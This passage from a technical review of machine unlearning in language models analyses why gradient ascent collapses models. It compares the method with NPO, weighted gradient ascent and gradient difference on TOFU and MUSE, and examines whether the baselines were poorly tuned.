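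The most extreme figure comes from a different task, removing passages of a Harry Potter novel from the language model OPT-2.7B. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from an earlier study that used gradient ascent for this. Perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) on Wikipedia text rose from about 16 to about $10^{71}$, which means the loss rose from 2.7 to roughly 164 per token. Guessing evenly among OPT's 50,000 or so tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The unlearned model therefore did far worse than chance, giving almost no probability to the correct tokens in ordinary text that it was not meant to forget. On Llama-2-7B, however, the same method raised perplexity only from 9 to 47.

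Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, exclude plain gradient ascent from their comparison of 14 methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". In their experiments it reduced model utility on TOFU to 0.000. They also plot a run in which the loss on retain data climbs into the hundreds within roughly ten steps. That run is weak evidence about the usual baseline because it starts from a model already modified by a variant of NPO, and each step uses a single example instead of a batch of 32.

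### NPO and its weight

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to remove the fault they saw in gradient ascent. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, relative to a frozen reference model. In unlearning there are only answers to avoid, so they drop the better answer from the DPO loss and use the original model as the reference. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives a whole answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it:

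$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(a \mid q)}$$

The NPO loss for one forget example is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ approaches zero and so does the loss, which can never become negative. To find the gradient, write $r^\beta$ as $e^{\beta \log r}$ and apply the chain rule. The original model is frozen, so only the current model's probability contributes:

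$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = W \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad W = \frac{2 r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

Gradient ascent has the same gradient as NPO, but with $W$ fixed at 1. For each example, NPO's gradient therefore points in the same direction as gradient ascent's, but its size depends on how much of the answer's probability remains.

| $\beta$ | $W$ at $r = 1$ | $W$ at $r = 10^{-10}$ | $W$ at $r = 10^{-30}$ |
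|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $2 \times 10^{-30}$ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These ratios are for whole answers, so the change per token is much smaller. In a 20-token answer, a ratio of $10^{-10}$ means that each token has kept about 32% of its original probability on average, and $10^{-30}$ means that each has kept about 3%. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO therefore starts at full strength, drops to about a fifth of that when the typical token has kept about a third of its original probability, and almost stops when it has kept about 3%.

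As the table suggests, NPO turns into gradient ascent when $\beta$ goes to zero. For any fixed ratio, $r^\beta$ then tends to 1, so $W$ tends to 2/2 = 1. The loss itself grows without limit, but only through a constant that doesn't affect training. Subtracting this constant gives

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{\beta \log r}}{2} \;\longrightarrow\; \log r$$

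because the fraction is approximately $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta \log r$ when $\beta$ is small. Since $\log r$ is the answer's current log-probability minus a constant, minimising it is gradient ascent. The two methods are therefore ends of a continuous range, and an NPO run with a very small $\beta$ should collapse much as gradient ascent does.

### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove their main theoretical result for logistic regression, a model with one logit and two possible labels. Each forget example has an input vector $x_i$ and a label of 0 or 1, and the model gives label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\langle x_i, \theta\rangle})$. The proof makes these assumptions:

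- There are no more forget examples than parameters, and no forget input is a combination of the others.
- The inputs and the starting parameters have bounded length.
- The forget inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by the number of forget examples $n$.
- Training uses plain gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$, which for NPO is at most 1.

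After $t$ steps of gradient ascent, the distance from the starting model lies between two fixed multiples of

$$\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

while for NPO it lies between two expressions of the form

$$C\sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + C' \, \frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

with positive constants $C$ and $C'$ that don't depend on $t$ or $n$. Gradient ascent thus moves away linearly in the number of steps, and NPO only logarithmically.

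The proof considers one example at a time. Near-orthogonality ensures that the other examples can change the effect of a step on this example's logit by at most half. Under gradient ascent, the correct label's logit therefore falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, since the push $1-p$ only grows as the label's probability $p$ drops. Under NPO, the weight $W$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\beta u}$, where $u$ is how far the logit has already fallen. So $u$ grows at a rate of roughly $c\,e^{-\beta u}$ and reaches about $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta c t)$ after time $t$, which is where the logarithm comes from.

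NPO therefore diverges too. Its loss never reaches its lower bound of zero, and the logit still heads towards minus infinity. The two methods differ in how fast they diverge, and at small $\beta$ the difference takes a while to appear. The next table gives the fall in the correct label's logit for a single forget example of length 1, with a step size of 1, a starting probability of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$.

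| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 99 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 53 |

The gap is very large after 1,000 steps but negligible after ten, even though a fall of seven is already enough to lower the label's probability from 0.5 to below 0.001.

### From logistic regression to language models

Zhang and colleagues' theorem measures distance only on the forget set. The distance is $\|X(\theta - \theta_{\text{init}})\|$, where the rows of $X$ are the forget inputs, so it is the combined change in the logits of the forget examples. Collapse, however, is damage to everything else. In the theorem's setting, every update is a combination of forget inputs, so a retain example orthogonal to all of them would keep exactly the same prediction even as gradient ascent diverged. The theorem proves the divergence, but this leads to collapse only if the forget and retain data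 overlap.

Even a small overlap between forget and retain examples can eventually cause damage. If a retain example's logit moves by 1% as much as the forget logit in the table, it shifts by 10 after 1,000 steps of gradient ascent and by about 0.5 after 1,000 steps of NPO. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 200 forget points, 1,000 retain points and a simple classifier, measuring the KL divergence from a retrained model on the retain data. Under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, the divergence kept growing, even at learning rates chosen to keep training stable for all 2,000 steps. Under NPO with a retain loss, it rose slowly and then levelled off.

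For language models, the best evidence of overlap comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. They ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU's 5% forget set with Llama-2-7B for about 60 updates. At each step they took the dot product of the unlearning gradient with the gradient of the loss on other data, which is the first-order estimate of spillover described in the previous section. The estimated damage to retained data tracked the estimated forgetting in both size and timing, and the gradients for the two sets were far from orthogonal. The effect was largest in the early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge.

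The same measurements fit the theorem less well on the timing of the damage. Most of it occurred between steps 20 and 40, after which the estimates for most of the network returned almost to zero. Wang and colleagues describe this as the objective reaching "its empirical convergence stage", although the objective has no minimum. Only the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into logits, kept a large effect, and they suggest that it was scaling its values to lower the objective further. So a language model loses most of its capability in a short burst, whereas the logistic model drifts at a constant rate.

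The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, in which a gradient a hundred times smaller gives a step a hundred times smaller. Typical TOFU runs use AdamW, which rescales gradients and so eventually cancels any shrinkage that affects all examples equally, but a short run ends before this happens. If a parameter's gradient is 1 for ten steps and then drops to 0.01, then with AdamW's usual defaults the large early gradients still dominate the running average of squared gradients at step 60, and the steps are only about 3% of full size. They would return to full size after several thousand more steps. NPO's protection should therefore survive the 60 to 125 updates of a typical TOFU run, but for a reason the theorem doesn't cover.

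Longer answers help NPO. Yin and colleagues derive the push on a single token's logit for a multi-token answer, which in the notation used here is $W(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. All the tokens in an answer share one $W$, which depends on the product $r$ of their probability ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, if all 20 tokens of an answer fall to a tenth of their original probability, $r^{0.1}$ is $0.1^2$, or 0.01, and $W$ is 0.02. If a single label falls by the same factor, $W$ is 0.89. In a 20-token answer, $\beta = 0.1$ therefore acts much like $\beta = 2$ on each token, and NPO departs from gradient ascent far sooner than in the logistic example.

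This probably also explains why NPO behaved like gradient difference with a rescaled ascent term in one study, a result that seems to count against NPO. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then unlearned either a whole class of digits or a random set of images. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ kept its weights nearly uniform. Each image has one label, not 20 tokens, so its probability ratio never gets small enough for the weight to fade.

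### Changing only the push

A more direct test is to make the ascent term fade and leave the rest of the training alone. Wang and colleagues came close to this with weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies each token's log-probability by the token's own probability raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \log p_i$$

If the weight is treated as a constant within each step, the gradient on a token's logit has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight reduces this size from 0.1 to 0.06 for a token with probability 0.9, and from 0.99 to about $10^{-10}$ for a token with probability 0.01.

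Their comparison on TOFU used Llama-2-7B, a KL penalty throughout, and the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for each method. The table shows model utility.

| Method, with KL penalty | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

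This is the strongest single piece of evidence that the persistent push causes the collapse. Both kinds of ascent lower the same log-probabilities on the same data, but plain gradient ascent destroys the model, while Wang and colleagues' version leaves its utility almost unchanged. However, Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$, and plain gradient ascent has no such setting.

WGA also didn't come close to matching a retrained model on the larger forget sets. Its forget quality on the 5% set was about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, lower than the collapsed model's $4 \times 10^{-6}$. Gradient ascent that weakens during training can preserve a model's general ability without making the model behave as if it had never seen the data.

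Wang and colleagues' own account of why WGA helps needs a correction. They write the gradient ascent gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

and blame the factor $1/p$, which becomes huge as a token's probability falls. But $\nabla_\theta\, p$ shrinks at the same time. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so the $p$ cancels and leaves the familiar $1-p$. The push never explodes at the level of the logits. It just fails to fade, and any further growth in the gradient has to come from deeper in the network.

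They also found weaknesses in NPO's weighting. It generally favours examples that do little harm to retained data, which helps to preserve the model. But these examples often contribute little to forgetting, and NPO still gives some harmful examples fairly large weights. Part of the problem is that NPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. When Wang and colleagues computed the weight separately for each token, utility on the 5% set rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

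Pang and colleagues tried to stabilise gradient ascent without making its push fade. Their smoothed gradient ascent (SGA) pairs each forget example with $K - 1$ "normal" ones, which are similar retain examples, safe replies or answers written by GPT-4o-mini. It borrows its weights from label smoothing, a technique that moves part of a training target from the correct class to the others. A smoothing rate $s$ gives these weights, where a negative weight means ascent and a positive one means ordinary training:

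$$\text{forget example: } -\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}s\right), \qquad \text{each normal example: } -\frac{s}{K}$$

Plain gradient ascent is the case $s = 0$. The paper's formulas don't treat the sign of $s$ consistently, but with these weights the model learns from the normal examples only when $s$ is negative. If $K = 5$ and $s = -2$, the forget example has a weight of −2.6 and the four normal examples have weights of 0.4 each, or 1.6 in total. For any such $s$, the size of the forget weight exceeds the total normal weight by exactly 1. SGA therefore amounts to gradient difference on specially chosen data, with a retain weight that, relative to the forget weight, can approach 1 but never reach it.

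The results fit the view that gradient ascent's persistent push needs a stronger counterweight. On OPT-2.7B, perplexity fell from about $10^{71}$ under plain gradient ascent to $7 \times 10^5$ at $s = -2$, which is still worse than guessing evenly among all tokens. On MUSE-News, SGA raised the score for retained knowledge from 0 to 1.9, compared with 55.2 for the original model. It did better on Llama-2-7B in the Harry Potter task, where the best setting reduced perplexity from 47 to 11.

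### The missing target

Gradient ascent also has no term that refers to the model it is supposed to produce. Zhao and colleagues work this out for linear regression with squared loss and a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large parameters. They calculate where each method would end up if it ran to completion, and how far its outputs would then be from those of the retrained model. The end point of plain gradient ascent depends only on the forget data and keeps nothing the model learned from the retain set.

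A case with one forget example shows how this happens. Let its input $x_f$ have length 1 and its correct output be 1, and let $c$ be the strength of the ascent term divided by $\lambda$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\theta = -\frac{c}{1-c}\,x_f$$

If $c$ is 0.1, the model predicts −0.11 for the forget example, and if $c$ is 0.5, it predicts −1. It predicts zero for any input orthogonal to the forget example, whatever it predicted for that input before unlearning. When $c$ reaches 1, the objective no longer has a minimum, and the parameters grow without limit.

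Zhao and colleagues compared these end points with retrained models on two image data sets. The outputs after gradient ascent differed from those of the retrained models by 0.7 to 3 nats of KL divergence, compared with at most $10^{-5}$ for the methods that include a retain loss. The setup partly explains this gap, because for gradient difference and NPO they started the search for the end point at the retrained model and used a weak ascent term.

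Real unlearning runs also stop long before any such end point, and Zhao and colleagues say that their theory doesn't apply to early-stopped gradient ascent. In TOFU, for example, the learning rate is $10^{-5}$ and the weight decay is 0.01, so over 60 updates weight decay shrinks the parameters by less than one part in 100,000, which is too little to erase anything. The linear analysis describes where gradient ascent would eventually end up, but the damage in a real run comes from the first few dozen steps in that direction.

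If the missing target is the real fault, a fading push is only a partial remedy, because when it stops depends on how far the model has moved, not on where the retrained model is. Yin and colleagues argue that it stops too early. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. Across 14 methods and three sizes of Llama 3 model, the unlearned model still favoured the correct token more than a retrained model did in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was a gradient difference run that had lost its general ability. Fine-tuning on 20 forget examples brought back much of the rest of the forget set.

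Their remedy restores a push that persists, but ties it to a target. The extra loss term pushes each correct token's margin down with a strength of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(m - m_{\text{retrained}})}}$$

where $m$ is the current margin. The strength is 0.99 when the margin is 1 above the retrained model's, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.01 when the margin is 1 below. A KL penalty on unrelated instructions limits the side effects. Models trained this way were much harder to restore by fine-tuning, but on the 1-billion-parameter model average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Their margins also ended up about 31 below the retrained model's on average, so the target didn't stop the movement where it should have. A persistent push seems to be costly even when the objective specifies where to stop.

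### Collapse under a fading push

NPO, whose loss is bounded, can also ruin a model, which suggests that gradient ascent's unbounded loss is not the whole cause. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran NPO on TOFU's 5% forget set for ten epochs of six updates each, and model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. In the MUSE-News results that Pang and colleagues reproduce, NPO and gradient ascent both score zero for retained knowledge. Some gradient ascent runs also do little harm. In Pang and colleagues' own tests on TOFU's 1% set, gradient ascent lowered Llama-2-7B's utility from 0.624 to 0.599.

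The runs that do little harm are easy to reconcile with the theory, because the 1% task involves so few updates. The NPO collapses are harder to reconcile, but the damage may come early. NPO starts with the same gradient as gradient ascent, and this gradient shrinks only after the answers have lost much of their probability. By then the shared parameters may already have moved too far. The theorem compares the two methods over many steps and gives no guarantee about the first few dozen.

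Zhou and colleagues blame the choice of tokens instead. Both methods lower the probability of every token in an answer, including words such as "the" and "is" that the model needs everywhere. To test this, they had ChatGPT-4 mark the words that carried the unwanted facts and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the unmarked words also rose, although the objective didn't act on them, so the damage spread from the targeted words to the rest of their sentences. Utility declined much more slowly once they added ordinary training on the unmarked words.

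## The case that the baselines were poorly tuned

How much damage gradient ascent does depends on when it stops and, if the objective has a retain or KL term, on the weight of that term. The baselines may therefore have done poorly because researchers tuned their own new methods but ran the baselines at the benchmark's default settings. The most likely problem is the retain weight, which both the TOFU and NPO papers left at 1. Nobody has explained why 1 should be the right value.

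*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same learning rate, batch size and warm-up for most of the eleven methods it compares, and gives both terms of gradient difference a weight of 1. It stops plain gradient ascent after at most 2.5 epochs because the full ten would collapse the model.

Under both explanations, gradient ascent ruins a model if it runs long enough. They differ on whether a well-chosen run can produce a good result before that happens. If poor tuning is to blame, a careful search should find a reasonably wide range of settings at which the simple methods compete with NPO, not just one lucky value.

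### An early success with plain ascent

Jang and colleagues provide the best early evidence that plain ascent can work. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-Neo models to forget 32 passages at once from the Pile, the text collection used to pretrain the models. They repeated this with five random selections of passages.

The stopping rule used two scores, memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model ranks first, given the preceding text. For extraction likelihood, the model continues the passage from prefixes of every length, and the score is the average share of ten-token runs in its continuations that also occur in the real text. The thresholds came from 10,000 unseen passages. For the largest model, they were 34% for memorisation accuracy and 5.5% for extraction likelihood.

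| Model size | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Nine classification tasks (accuracy, %) | Four dialogue tasks (F1, %) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 14 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 11 |

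The largest model forgot the passages with almost no drop in performance on these tasks, while the medium-sized one lost about a quarter of its dialogue score. But perplexity on ordinary text rose. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent spread the models' probabilities more evenly without changing which option ranked highest, and a classification task wouldn't measure that.

These runs were roughly as aggressive as those for TOFU's largest task. Their learning rate was five times TOFU's, so eleven updates amount to about 54 at TOFU's rate, close to the 62 in that task. The comparison is only rough because the models differ. A more important difference is that Jang and colleagues used results on the forget data to decide when to stop, whereas TOFU fixes the number of epochs in advance.

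The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to tuning. Jang and colleagues unlearned scattered passages of pretraining text and tested for damage on general tasks. TOFU also tests for damage on questions that closely resemble the forget set, where it is more likely and easier to detect.

Plain ascent had limits even in the easier setting. When Jang and colleagues removed 128 passages at once, average classification accuracy fell to about 44% for both larger models, and one run of the largest ended at 34.8%. When they split the same passages into four groups of 32 and removed one group after another, the drop almost disappeared. Later groups needed only one or two updates, possibly because their passages resembled the earlier ones. The objective and the data were the same, so the schedule alone explains the difference. The type of text also mattered. In a test with eight passages and ten updates,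 forgetting company emails lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting patent backgrounds lowered it by 4.5.

### Mixing weights to match retention

NPO did not exist in 2022, so Jang and colleagues could not compare ascent with it. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, which shares a first author with the paper on weighted gradient ascent. They wanted to address the difficulty of ranking two methods when one forgets more and the other retains more. For Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% forget set, extraction strength before unlearning was 0.83 on both the forget set and the retained questions. Gradient ascent reduced it to zero on both, while NPO reduced it to 0.16 on the forget set and 0.69 on the retained questions.

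Their solution has two stages. They first tuned each method. For gradient difference, GA+KL and NPO (which they ran with its own KL penalty), they tried weights of 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 20, 50 and 100 on the retain or KL term. They chose 2 for gradient difference, 10 for GA+KL and 20 for NPO, set NPO's $\beta$ to 0.5, and used these values for every forget set and both models. They trained for five epochs with a batch size of 16.

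The second stage weakens each unlearned model until its retained performance is acceptable. It does this by averaging the model's parameters with those of the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the unlearned one. If unlearning moved a parameter from 2.0 to 3.0, then $\alpha = 0.3$ puts it at 2.3. For each method, Wang and colleagues searched for the largest $\alpha$ that kept extraction strength on retained questions above 90% of its original value for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5. They measured this on 400 questions not used in unlearning. With retention roughly equal, they compared methods only by how much of the forget set remained extractable.

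They could have matched retention by adjusting each method's settings instead, but they found that small changes altered the results abruptly, and every adjustment would have needed a new training run. Mixing changes the model more smoothly and takes little compute.

The table gives extraction strength on the forget set after mixing, where lower is better.

| Model and forget set | Before unlearning | GradDiff | GA+KL | NPO | GA |
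|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.804 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.254 | 0.133 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.774 | 0.339 | 0.095 | 0.110 | 0.703 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.831 | 0.098 | 0.279 | 0.370 | 0.492 |
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.597 | 0.345 | 0.212 | 0.126 | 0.375 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.562 | 0.414 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.296 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.530 | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.350 | 0.249 |

On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, gradient difference left about a quarter as much extractable text as NPO did. RMU, a newer method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget text, scored 0.753 on the same measure, barely better than the original model. Wang and colleagues concluded that gradient ascent variants "remain promising" if they include a retain or KL term.

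On the 10% set, the ranking for Phi-1.5 is the exact reverse of the ranking for Llama-2-7B, with plain ascent best and gradient difference worst. One of the two regularised baselines performs best on all three Llama-2-7B tasks, but neither performs best on any Phi-1.5 task.

Wang and colleagues attribute plain ascent's good scores to overfitting, meaning that it suppressed the exact wording of the answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Their results on paraphrased questions partly support this. On Phi-1.5's 10% set, gradient difference left a score of 0.035 on these questions, GA+KL 0.092, NPO 0.128 and plain ascent 0.162, which is the same order as on Llama-2-7B with the original wording. But on Llama-2-7B, paraphrasing removed nearly all of gradient difference's advantage, leaving it at 0.120, compared with 0.124 for both GA+KL and NPO.

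### How much of this came from tuning

Wang and colleagues also published the calibrated results for every weight they tried, so it is possible to see what tuning contributed. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B on the 10% forget set:

| Weight on retain or KL term | GradDiff | GA+KL | NPO ($\beta$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.425 | 0.614 |
| 2 | **0.098** | 0.616 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.448 |
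| 7 | 0.393 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.277 | **0.279** | 0.321 |
| 20 | 0.291 | 0.298 | **0.370** |
| 50 | 0.728 | 0.313 | 0.344 |
| 100 | 0.779 | 0.413 | 0.386 |

(Bold marks the weights that Wang and colleagues chose.)

At the usual weight of 1, gradient difference already beat NPO by a wide margin. Tuning then lowered all three scores, and NPO's fell the most. So poor tuning can't explain why the baselines do better here than in earlier studies. Most of that improvement must come from the other things Wang and colleagues did differently, above all the mixing and the choice of score.

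The table does support the weaker claim that a weight of 1 is a poor default for a KL penalty. Both methods with a KL penalty improve a good deal when the weight rises from 1 to 10, and they stay better over a broad range above 10. Gradient difference is less regular: its winning score, at a weight of 2, is an isolated dip, with scores about three times as high on either side. At a weight of 10, the three methods score within 0.05 of one another.

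Some of this irregularity is probably noise. NPO with a weight of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$ appears in two of the tuning tables, with scores of 0.497 and 0.606 on the 5% set. If identical settings can give scores 0.11 apart, a dip of 0.2 at a single weight is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 2 everywhere, so they didn't pick it just to win the 10% comparison. On the 5% set it worked against them, because a weight of 4 would have given gradient difference 0.090 instead of 0.339.

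### Further tricks

Wang and colleagues next tried five adjustments to GA+KL: learning rate, batch size, early stopping, temperature scaling and loss selection. Loss selection, which applies ascent only to the tokens with the largest losses, was unreliable, and on the 10% set with Llama-2-7B the score rose from 0.279 to 0.471.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $\chi$ before the softmax, in the ascent term only. The downward push on the correct token's logit changes from $1 - p$ to

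$$\frac{1 - p'}{\chi}$$

where $p'$ is the token's probability under the softened distribution. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and $\chi = 2$. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 then gets a push of 0.125 instead of 0.10, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.45 instead of 0.99. The push still doesn't fade, but its ceiling is halved relative to the KL term.

Wang and colleagues recommend temperature scaling by default, and it lowered the score to 0.073 for Llama-2-7B on the 10% set. But the mixed model in that comparison also retained less (0.685, compared with 0.777 without scaling), so looser matching may explain part of the gain. On the 5% sets, temperature scaling made forgetting worse for both models.

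Early stopping helped more consistently, improving forgetting with no loss of retention in five of the six combinations of model and forget set. For Llama-2-7B on the 5% set, for example, stopping after two epochs lowered the forget score from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised the retained score from 0.721 to 0.793. The tuning explanation predicts this result, but so does the view that the ascent objective is at fault.

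The common default learning rate of $10^{-5}$ seems to have been fine. On Llama-2-7B, it beat rates ten times higher and ten times lower on all three forget sets, though smaller changes might still have helped.

### Objections to the calibrated comparison

This comparison uses extraction strength both to set how far each model is weakened and to choose the winner. The metric measures exact wording. If a method makes the model rephrase all its answers while keeping the facts, its extraction strength on retained questions falls sharply, the calibration moves it most of the way back to the original model, and the forget set becomes extractable again. The calibration would not penalise a method that preserves phrasing but damages knowledge of real authors or world facts. Dorna and colleagues found extraction strength the most reliable of twelve metrics in their own tests, so it is a reasonable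 choice for measuring forgetting, but it is harder to defend as the only measure of retention.

Mixing may also favour some methods over others. It can weaken unlearning but never strengthen it, so it corrects only methods that forget too much. The mixed models also lie on a straight line between two sets of parameters, which is not the path that training took. A method can therefore do well because good models happen to lie on that line, even if training never passed near them. GA+KL depended heavily on mixing, which raised its extraction strength on Llama-2-7B's retained questions from 0.269 to 0.777. In the paper on weighted gradient ascent, where the reported models had no such correction, GA+KL's model utility on the same forget set was zero.

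One could answer that a method that works well with mixing is a good method, because mixing takes little compute and anyone can use it. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which combines the weights of several models and often gets better results than extensive tuning, supports this view. Mixing is then part of the treatment, though, so Wang and colleagues' result is about gradient difference plus mixing, which almost none of the disputed studies tested.

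Retained performance was also matched rather loosely. On Llama-2-7B's 10% set, the retained score should have stayed above 0.745, but plain ascent scored 0.702, while the other three methods scored close to 0.777. On Phi-1.5, the threshold was 0.421. Plain ascent (0.380) and NPO (0.407) fell below it, while gradient difference and GA+KL scored above 0.44. Plain ascent and NPO, the apparent winners on Phi-1.5, had therefore given up more retained performance, which explains at least some of the reversed order. The published search procedure may have caused these misses, since it returns the last mixture it tried even if that mixture is below the threshold.

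Finally, the ranking depends on how much loss of retention is acceptable. Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% comparison with lower thresholds and wrote that the order stayed the same, but their numbers for Llama-2-7B show otherwise:

| Retention required | GradDiff | GA+KL | NPO | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| 60% | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.281 | 0.158 |
| 90% | 0.330 | 0.094 | 0.116 | 0.701 |

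NPO ranks last of the four methods when a large loss is acceptable and second when only a small loss is. This makes sense if NPO is the more cautious method. Two groups using the same code and models could still rank the methods differently because they disagree about how much loss is acceptable.

### Later evidence

Later work has adopted the calibration without settling whether it is fair. *GRU* (2025) used it at 85%, 90% and 95% retention to test an improved training procedure against gradient ascent and NPO. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues used it to tune methods, allowing a 10% loss for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2-7B. They called these figures the default, but the original paper used 5% for Phi-1.5 and 10% for Llama-2-7B.

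The most direct contrary result is in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the first author of both papers. They swept the retain weights but did not mix the final models. Their overall score combined four measures of forgetting, including extraction strength, with model utility and fluency. On TOFU's 10% set, gradient difference scored 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50 on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, while NPO scored 0.58, 0.62 and 0.63. On the largest model NPO was better at both forgetting and retention, so no weighting of the two would reverse the order. The gap was smaller on the 5% set, and the methods tied on the 1% set with the largest model. On WMDP they performed almost equally.

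Dorna and colleagues' results fit the tuning view better. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, citing the earlier finding that tuning can greatly improve simple baselines. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for utility, while NPO scored 0.52 and 0.99. Gradient difference had the highest harmonic mean of the two scores among the eight methods, at 0.87, compared with 0.68 for NPO. When they added membership inference to the total, gradient difference dropped to last place because it had over-unlearned.

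The strongest independent support comes from models that take images as well as text. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, showed that using the same learning rate for every method can decide which one wins. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly beat GA+KL, which seemed to have no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, GA+KL won easily. They then tuned each of nine methods separately and tested the resulting models on questions not used in unlearning. Gradient difference came first on one model and second on the other. NPO came last on both, just behind plain gradient ascent.

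Their ranking subtracts the average forget score from the average retained score, which favours gradient difference. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where its average retained score rose from 57 to 63 during unlearning because the retain loss also teaches the model the expected answers. Accuracy on retained image questions with fixed options, however, fell from 72% to 48%. For NPO the two averages were almost equal at 44, so it had damaged both kinds of knowledge about equally. The search also did not make every baseline effective, as GA+KL barely changed most scores on the second model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

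Even if good settings exist, researchers must find them for each new task. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that all its baselines, including gradient difference and GA+KL, needed extensive learning-rate tuning to avoid either unlearning very little or collapsing. *UnlearningSoup* found that settings tuned on one model or data set often fail on another. Some later studies, such as *Learning What to Forget*, run an automated search for each method and benchmark.

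For gradient difference, the best balance between the ascent and retain terms varies widely. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) multiplies the ascent term by 0.4 on TOFU, 1 on MUSE-News and 0.01 on MUSE-Books. If the retain term keeps a weight of 1, this is equivalent to leaving the ascent term at 1 and weighting the retain term by 2.5, 1 and 100. Wang and colleagues chose a retain weight of 2 for TOFU, which is close to 2.5 but a fiftieth of the weight for MUSE-Books. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a variant called NGDiff adjusts the balance continually during training, based on the sizes of the two gradients, and also chooses its own learning rate. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, it had 40% higher model utility than standard gradient difference, with about the same amount of forgetting.

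## The case that studies are not measuring the same thing

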